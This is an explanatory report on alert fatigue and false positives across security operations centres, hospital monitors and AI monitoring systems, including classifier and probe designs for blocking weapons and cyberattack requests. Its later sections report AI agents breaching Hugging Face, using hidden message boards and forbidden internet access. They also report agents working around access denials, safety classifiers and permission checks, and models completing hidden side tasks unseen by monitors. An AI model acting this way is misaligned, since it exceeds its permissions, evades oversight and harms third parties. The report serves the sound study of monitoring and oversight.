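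The study is good evidence that a working SOC can receive thousands of alerts for each one linked to a successful attack, but much weaker evidence of how many alerts another organisation should expect. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of SOCs that adopt language models, notes that no standard benchmark exists. It cites reports of a few hundred to well over 10,000 alerts a day, but also a source in which the median organisation receives about 100 and the largest approach 1,000.

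These sources may be counting different things. Security practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish alerts, which individual tools raise, from "alarms", which a central system produces by combining several alerts. An organisation could have 10,000 alerts and 100 alarms on the same day.

### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study, "99% False Positives", quotes an estimate by a lead analyst at one security operations center (SOC). Other practitioners gave different figures. The researchers also surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs. One reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors raise an overwhelming number of alerts.

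Alahmadi and colleagues conclude from their 21 interviews that most of the 99% were benign triggers. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 99% figure came from an analyst at a British SOC, while the description of most alarms as benign triggers came from an interviewee at a Bulgarian one, and both were speaking from experience. Yang and colleagues found that benign triggers made up at least 49% of the alerts in their second period, which supports the general point but doesn't show what share of the 99% were benign triggers.

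An earlier study seems to contradict both, but researchers have read it differently. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people who work in SOCs. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, these interviewees did not see false positives as a significant problem. However, in *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) list high false positive rates among the problems the 2019 study found.

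One possible explanation is a difference in what people count as a false positive. If Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees didn't include benign triggers, they would have had less to complain about. But Alahmadi and colleagues' survey defined a false positive as a tool detecting a security event when there wasn't one, and most respondents still said these were frequent. That definition doesn't fully settle the matter, because respondents may have disagreed about whether something like an outdated version of Java is a "security event".

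The type of SOC may also matter. Five of the seven SOCs in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews monitor other organisations for a fee. Interviewees said that analysts in such firms pass on anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, and that customers don't always share enough about their networks. Five interviewees, one from each of these firms, named frequent false alarms as a weakness of intrusion detectors. None of the 11 interviewees from the two in-house SOCs did, although one called dealing with false positives tedious.

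This pattern would explain the disagreement if Kokulu and colleagues spoke mainly to in-house analysts. But it is based on interviews with very few people, and the interviewers didn't discuss every question in depth with all of them. False positives could also be common without being what bothers analysts most. A better test would be to have analysts in both kinds of SOC classify the same alerts and then rate how much of a burden each category is.

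### Can analysts justify their verdicts?

Most of these figures depend on somebody deciding which alerts were real. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts do this. They chose six cases, with 24 alerts in total, from the recent records of a European SOC. Twelve of its analysts, with access to their normal tools, had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

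| Case | Intended answer | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi network | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
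| Malicious script, already quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), compared with the 67% they would have scored by dismissing every case. On the two true alarms, they were right in 19 of 24 decisions.

Their explanations were much worse. The researchers accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or would help a colleague. By their count, 22 of the 57 explanations given with correct decisions passed (39%), although the results for individual cases add up to 23. The gap was clearest for the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one could explain that a firewall rule specifically allowed it.

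Moosmann and colleagues infer that the analysts relied on intuition, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. That seems plausible, since they had about five minutes per case. Analysts often complained of missing information, yet nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. This suggests that a team trying to reduce its workload could put such details in the alert itself.

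One of the study's correct answers is also uncertain. The summary lists the Windows connection check as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote classifies it as a true alarm because this machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts marked correct were wrong and the three marked wrong were right, which lowers the overall score from 83% to 75%. False positive rates depend on the same kind of judgement and are usually published without a detailed account of each case.

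A set procedure might make such judgements more reliable. Kersten and colleagues developed a four-stage process for junior analysts with the help of experienced ones. The junior analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, whether related alerts exist, what is known about the machine and whether there is evidence of an attack. Ten junior analysts each assessed 80 alerts from a pool of 200, and those who followed the process were 2.5 times more likely to be accurate. A tier 2 analyst from the SOC decided the correct answers, and a tier 2 analyst had also helped to design the process, so the improvement may partly reflect agreement with that analyst's way of working.

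### Why vendors' surveys are weak evidence

Many widely quoted claims about ignored alerts come from surveys that security companies pay for. The survey *Common and Best Practices for Security Operations Centers* (Crowley and Pescatore, 2019) lists eight sponsors on its cover. Dark Reading's *Suffering SOC Saga Continues* reports on a survey that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted for the security company Devo. Companies that sell tools for handling alerts benefit when the problem looks large, though sponsorship doesn't make the answers wrong.

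The larger problem is that respondents can't know how many alerts matter, because nobody in the SOC can tell whether an alert mattered if it wasn't investigated. Surveys can more reliably record how people feel. Yang and colleagues' conference slides cite a survey in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that their team had too many alerts to cope with. This is useful to know, but a team could feel that way whether it received 50 alerts a day or 50,000.

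Some vendors count alerts instead of relying on surveys. An article in The Hacker News (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million alerts, including low-severity ones that SOCs usually leave alone. Intezer used a product it sells to investigate the alerts and decide which were threats. The article gives the product's accuracy as 98%. If that applies to all 25 million alerts, 500,000 verdicts were wrong, and if fewer than 2% of the alerts were real threats, a product that dismissed everything would have been at least as accurate. The analysis would be more convincing if independent analysts re-investigated a random sample of the alerts, including ones the product had dismissed.

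### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals can sometimes measure false alarms more directly, because they can store the signals that caused them. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care. In 31 days the monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

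Specially trained nurses then compared 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false, meaning the patient didn't have the rhythm the monitor reported. This figure doesn't include alarms with benign triggers, such as a harmless irregularity that staff already know about, so the share of alarms that needed no response may have been higher.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier research in which 86% to 99.5% of hospital alarms were false and nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers contribute to this by purposely giving monitors a low specificity, presumably because missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than raising a false alarm.

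### A sepsis model with too many alerts

Bedside monitors mostly apply simple limits to a patient's vital signs. Epic, which sells electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of about 7%.

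At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its recall) and 17% of those without (its false positive rate), so it was only about twice as likely to flag a patient with sepsis as one without it. Sepsis was fairly common here, unlike successful attacks on a computer network, so rarity can't explain most of the false alerts. A detector with the same recall and a false positive rate of 1% would have had a precision of about 70%.

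The Michigan figures come from an old version of the model and don't show how well the current one performs. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Teams that monitor AI systems

Very little comparable data exists about teams that monitor AI systems. Some developers publish alert counts or error rates for their own monitors, but these rarely show how much work reaches reviewers or how often that work uncovers a real threat. The figures from SOCs and hospitals are poor substitutes. Strangers scanning an open network caused more than a quarter of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' second period, and loose sensors can set off a bedside monitor. A team that reviews a coding agent's actions would face different kinds of false alarms, and these studies can't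 be used to estimate how common each kind would be.

A useful study would count the actions or conversations a monitor checked, the alerts it raised and the alerts people opened, and record how long each review took. It would also separate false alarms from benign triggers and failed attempts, with enough detail for someone else to check the verdicts. To estimate recall, the developer would need a way to find incidents without relying on the monitor. Yang and colleagues knew that Zeek had missed four of 11 attacks only because users and administrators had reported them.

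## Do people ignore alerts because too many are false?

Counts of alerts don't show how people react to them. The usual account is that false alarms teach people to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Laboratory experiments support part of this account, although most participants kept responding to at least some alarms.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 university students with alarms of low, medium or high urgency while they worked on other tasks. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. This share is the alarms' precision, which researchers in this field usually call reliability.

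About 90% of the students responded to alarms at a rate close to the share that were true, a pattern usually called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none. The alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the other task had only modest effects on response rates. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports the same result.

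Matching is a poor strategy if all mistakes are equally bad and people can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a precision of p, someone who responds to a random share p of the alarms makes the right choice p² + (1 − p)² of the time. That is 62.5% of the time at a precision of either 25% or 75%. Ignoring every alarm at 25% precision, or responding to every alarm at 75%, would be right 75% of the time.

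In security, a missed threat and a false alarm rarely cost the same. An alert is worth checking if p × L > c, where p is the probability that the alert is real, L is the loss that a response would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. If a check costs $10 and catching a threat saves $100,000, checking is worthwhile even at a precision of 0.02%. But a team with time for only 500 alerts a day has to leave one unopened for each one it opens. It should open those with the highest p × L, and leaving the rest isn't a sign of fatigue.

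At the chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day, the monitor's alert threshold was set to suit its reviewers' time. The monitor flagged 90% of harmful conversations, and 18% of its alerts were correct. If reviewers used probability matching and acted on a random 18% of the alerts, only about 16% of the harmful conversations would get a response.

That is a pessimistic case. Bliss tested no precision below 25%, and reviewers can read the conversation instead of choosing at random. People ignore far fewer unreliable alarms when they can check them against other information, even if checking takes effort. How busy they are with other tasks also matters.

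### Slower and more easily misled

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied people who could check the alerts themselves. Each of the 32 students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a system failure, and the student had to press a button.

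Eight students had no help. The others had an automated aid meant to sound an alert when there was a failure. The aid was perfect for eight of them, prone to false alarms for another eight, and prone to misses for the last eight. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
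|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 80 trials | none | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Precision of the aid | n/a | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Recall of the aid | n/a | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| The same, after a true alert | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The last row, d′, measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, where 0 means they were guessing. Students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than students with no aid, and took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with a perfect aid.

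However, they didn't ignore the alerts. They agreed with 93% of the true ones, compared with 100% in the group whose aid was prone to misses, and with 35% of the false ones. When these rates are combined with those for silent trials, the false-alarm group reported about 93% of all failures and the miss group about 96%. The groups differed more on normal trials, where people reported a failure that hadn't happened about 30% of the time with false alarms, 18% with misses and 7% with a perfect aid. In this experiment, false alarms mainly made people slower and led them to report problems that didn't exist.

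The false alarms also affected behaviour when the aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is leaving the gauge alone when there is no alert. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet even in trials with no alert and no failure, they controlled the ball worse than the group with a perfect aid, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge.

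Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. But their aids also differed in how often they sounded, with 72 alerts in one group and 8 in the other. They acknowledge that the number of interruptions might explain part of the result and suggest equalising it in future work. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm caused by false alerts from the harm caused by frequent ones.

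The conclusion also depends on people catching the failures that the aid misses. The students caught 95% of those failures because the gauge was in front of them. Nobody can watch 10 million conversations, so a harmful conversation that the monitor misses will usually go unnoticed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an operator of an AI monitor is better off missing threats than raising false alarms.

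### Missing threats because they are rare

People also miss things simply because they are rare, even when no detector is involved. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray scans of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

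*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found a similar effect in a simulated office job. Each participant dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in that group received only three attacks, so we can't infer much about any individual, but the result makes it less likely that the luggage effect is specific to searching pictures.

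Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox. A better email filter removes more attacks, so those that get through are rarer and people are more likely to fall for them. A more precise monitor should instead help a team that reads only alerts, because real threats become more common among the cases the team sees.

Observers can miss more targets when targets are rarer, even if they try just as hard. Suppose an observer's evidence follows one normal distribution when a target is present and another when it is absent, with the means three standard deviations apart. To make as few mistakes as possible, the observer should report a target only when the evidence is more than (1 − π) / π times as likely with a target as without one, where π is the share of cases with a target. The table compares how many targets this ideal observer would miss with how many the volunteers missed.

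| Share of cases with a target | Missed by Wolfe's volunteers | Missed by the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

The ideal observer doesn't get tired or bored, but it misses more rare targets than the volunteers did because the calculation counts a miss as no worse than a false report. If a miss counted 99 times as much as a false report, the ideal observer would miss only 7% of targets at the 1% rate. A team leader who wants reviewers to escalate when unsure therefore has to tell them how much worse a miss is, and avoid penalising them for every unnecessary escalation.

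### When doctors override alerts

Hospital records show how people respond to alerts in their normal work. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts shown to clinicians as they prescribed drugs. Clinicians overrode just over half of them. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate.

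The override rate was a poor guide to whether clinicians had good reasons for overriding alerts. They overrode 77% of alerts about patients' allergies and 78% of alerts about doses for people with kidney problems. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates could not have known that most of the allergy alerts were unnecessary, while clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts.

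These judgements can show whether clinicians were right to dismiss an alert, but not why they did. Ancker and colleagues' study of primary care clinicians offers better evidence about causes, because it measured workload separately from the number of alerts and how repetitive they were. The number of patients and appointments made no clear difference to whether clinicians accepted an alert. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

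The effect of repeats suggests that clinicians ignore reminders that aren't relevant, since a clinician who has already considered a reminder learns nothing from seeing it again. The effect of additional reminders could come from overload, but it could also come from differences between patients. People with several illnesses set off more reminders, and their doctors may reasonably put the most urgent problem first. A hospital could test whether overload is the cause by randomly hiding some low-value reminders and checking whether clinicians accept more of the others.

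### Telling fatigue from a reasonable dismissal

A low response rate could therefore come from fatigue, overload, reasoned distrust or a correct decision about each alert. Bliss' experiment shows that people adjust their responses to an alarm's precision, which reasoned distrust could explain without fatigue. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues changed precision and the number of alerts together, so it can't separate the effect of distrust from that of frequent interruptions.

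Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, an Australian research centre's discussion of public warnings, notes that people who carry on with their daily routines after a warning have often paid attention to it and reacted in some other way. It also points out that researchers who call the cry-wolf effect a myth sometimes concede that it occurs.

A stronger test of fatigue keeps the alerts the same and varies how many a person has already seen. Ancker and colleagues did this with newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. In a similar test of permission requests by Anthropic, testers blocked fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session.

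Even that decline could come from learning. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, the chance that the next request is dangerous is 1 / (n + 2) after n harmless ones, which is 14% after five and about 2% after 50. A tester who reasoned like this would look less carefully later in the session, even without being tired.

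Two changes to the experiment would help separate the effects of tiredness and learning. Researchers could tell testers at the start how many requests will be dangerous, which would leave them less to learn. They could also give some testers a break halfway through. If these testers then blocked more of the dangerous commands than testers who had no break, tiredness would be the better explanation, because a break doesn't change what they have learnt about the requests.

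### Target's malware alerts

Real incidents seldom provide such clean comparisons. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue because Target's security software had detected the attack.

*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, describes warnings that Target received during the breach. On 30 November, software from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts about malware for moving data out of Target's network. It raised more when the attackers updated the malware around 2 December. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. The company investigated only after the US Justice Department contacted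 it on 12 December.

Target's security team in Bangalore received the alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story based partly on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. A spokeswoman quoted in the Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If that is right, someone read the alerts but misjudged them.

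The evidence that false alarms caused the mistake is mostly conjecture. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff wrote that Target's team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was raising alarms frequently, but didn't establish that it was. Two outside security experts, drawing on their experience with FireEye's software at other organisations, told Reuters that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. According to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), Businessweek's investigation suggested that staff may not have trusted the software.

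The one first-hand account of the workload is Mulligan's (2014) Senate testimony as Target's chief financial officer, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*. He said that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, which its tools reduced to a few hundred events for the SOC, and that the SOC opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. If each event took ten minutes to review, 300 events would take 50 hours, or just over six eight-hour shifts. That seems manageable for a large retailer with a team working around the clock. But Mulligan didn't say how many analysts there were, and a few hundred mostly harmless events a day could still wear people down.

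Missing context is a better-supported explanation. The alert labeled the threat "malware.binary", and the experts told Reuters that security staff don't usually get excited about such generic alerts because they contain little information. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, the software had reportedly also identified the servers to which the malware would send the data, so an analyst who investigated might have found good reason to worry. The sources don't identify who in Minneapolis was responsible for investigating, so unclear responsibility is possible but unproven.

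Lack of authority seems less likely, because Target's security team had kept the decision for itself. FireEye's software could delete malware automatically, but MPR News reports that the team had turned this function off. A security chief at another company called this normal, since teams want to make the final decision. The experts who spoke to Reuters gave another reason for turning it off: it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could stop a company's email and web traffic. If Target had the same concern, false alarms did contribute to the breach, by making an automatic response too disruptive to use. Low precision would then have done harm even if no analyst was tired.

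Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blames Target's incident response. That explanation fits the record better than alert fatigue does, but the record draws on few independent sources. The committee's staff worked from media reports and expert analyses, and took the key facts about FireEye's alerts from the same Businessweek investigation that the news stories used. Better evidence would include how many alerts FireEye raised that day, how many earlier ones had been false, and what the analysts wrote when they decided not to follow up.

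### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The record is more detailed for a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke in while OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier warnings and the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' involvement.

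| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared server failed | Responders found that the server was compromised, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July |
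| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found evidence linking its agents to the breach |

Alert volume doesn't explain the decision on 27 June very well. Responders opened the alert, investigated it and found its source two weeks before the breach. They also discovered that agents were using the shared server as a message board. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue.

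One plausible reason is that the alert seemed to have a harmless cause. A test of hacking skills produces activity that resembles hacking, so a port sweep would be unsurprising. But this doesn't explain the message board, which wasn't part of the test. On-call staff may also have learnt to expect such alerts after seeing many in earlier tests. OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, so this is possible, but its account includes no evidence of it.

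The evidence more strongly suggests that information didn't reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen activity on the message board in May, and responders found it again on 27 June. Yet during the response on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They fixed the compromised server, and testing started again the next day. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

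Unclear ownership could explain why people didn't pass the information on. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that a response may need people from several specialist teams. The company plans to specify which teams must take part, which kinds of behaviour they must escalate, and who can decide to pause or end the work. These plans suggest that these points were unclear before, though a company may also fix weaknesses that didn't cause the incident.

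It is less clear whether responders lacked the authority to stop the test. They advised against stopping it on 27 June, so there is no sign that they wanted to but couldn't. OpenAI has since given staff who receive its most severe alerts the option to end the experiments involved. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor raised 20 severe alerts a week and responders could rule out only 15 of them in time, they would have to pause five activities. If false alarms kept stopping their work, researchers would soon press for a higher threshold or a longer deadline. The rule will be easier to keep if severe alerts are rare or include enough context for responders to check them quickly.

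OpenAI is also extending its use of monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and the one of 5 July came six days before, so another alert would have helped only if responders had treated it differently. OpenAI's claim is also based on a test of one known incident in hindsight, which doesn't show how often the same monitor would raise a severe alert over a harmless experiment.

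## What have AI developers reported about their own monitors?

In March 2026, four months before the breach, OpenAI published figures on how often a monitor of this kind raises alerts. The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews what the coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff do. OpenAI monitors these agents because they can reach some of the company's systems and read the code of its safeguards.

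### A thousand alerts in five months

According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reviews the agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end. It reads the full record, including the messages, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call and its result. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level. People see only the cases that look like a problem. Moderate alerts went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. The highest level is for rare and serious cases, such as an agent following a coherent secret plan.

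In one case an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a task into steps that each looked harmless, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged these workarounds. Rewording the instructions made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of records. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert and none triggered the highest level, so the moderate alert rate was at most about 1 in 10,000. The monitor raised roughly seven alerts a day, which one person could review in a little over an hour at ten minutes each.

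The alert rate counts true and false alerts together, so it isn't a false positive rate. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the agents. If 700 alerts were correct and 300 were false, precision would be 70% and the false positive rate about 3 in 100,000. If only 100 were correct, the alert rate would be the same, but precision would be 10% and the false positive rate about 9 in 100,000. Even if every moderate alert were false, the false positive rate at that severity would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the 1% used in the MOOD tests. False alerts of lower severity would add to that rate.

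The alert rate doesn't measure missed cases either. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. IT Brief UK doesn't give the number of employee reports. If there were ten, the monitor's true recall on such cases could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Employees also report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. It says the monitor leaves less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered, but for 10 million records that could be up to 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts.

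Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 sometimes working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure looks similar to the earlier one, but it measures how often monitoring found problems and doesn't show how many harmless alerts reviewers dismissed.

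Anthropic also tested how often a model could complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Some of the other attempts may have failed because the model couldn't do the task, so the monitor's recall could be lower than 78%.

### A written definition of the threat

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a narrower job than a monitor of coding agents, which has to recognise many kinds of misbehaviour. The classifiers are meant to block information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define this threat class in a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals,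 purify them and scale up their production, while the permitted content includes the names of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry.

The developers use the same list to generate training data. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes replies that only refuse. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples so that the classifiers don't learn only one style of wording, and add harmless requests from outside contractors. The permitted categories are meant to reduce false positives. Without them, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as a threat.

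One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the reply as the model writes it, and at each token it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. As with a drift detector that runs many tests, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of estimates, so long harmless replies are more likely to be cut off than short ones.

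The classifiers raised the share of refused requests on live traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on jailbreaks kept out of training, the system refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. At the invented chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, an extra 0.38% would be 38,000 refusals a day. Some might be correct, but nearly all would be false if weapons requests are rare.

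### One refusal in 2,000

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each reply together with its prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. This increased compute use by half. To reduce it, they built a cascade, in which a small classifier read all traffic and a larger one examined only the roughly 10% that the small one flagged.

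In the final version, a probe does the first stage. It uses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. At token t, it calculates a weighted sum of the activations from all layers, zₜ. In training, the developers average this over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In a 16-token average, one token whose score is 16 too high raises the average by only 1, so a single high score no longer stops a harmless reply. In live use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens has the same effect.

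A second change is in how the probe learns. Each training conversation has a single label, but a harmful conversation and a harmless one can open with the same harmless words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm during that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty.

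When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this version with the earlier ones.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
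| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The second stage, a model that reads the probe's alerts, therefore cleared about 99% of them. A team of analysts could not work with a first-stage detector that escalated so much traffic.

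Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the redesign. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it. These small differences may not mean much, because the systems protected different Claude models. The redesign did clearly reduce the running cost, and by a large amount.

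A system's refusal rate depends on the traffic it receives. The developers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on live traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. An average over all traffic can hide a higher refusal rate on such requests. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, a system with an average refusal rate of 0.05% would refuse 5% of those requests.

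### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind test probes meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Harmless traffic is harder to distinguish here because legitimate security work uses much of the same language.

DeepMind chooses the alert threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of the error rates on a validation set. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. A rise of one percentage point in ordinary false positives therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. But because attacks are much rarer than ordinary prompts, a single missed attack can still count far more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, it counts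 about 10,000 times as much.

Long prompts are especially difficult to monitor because Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them. The test prompts combined a request with large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. DeepMind trained most of its probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table gives results for three of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts by following written instructions.

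| Monitor | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
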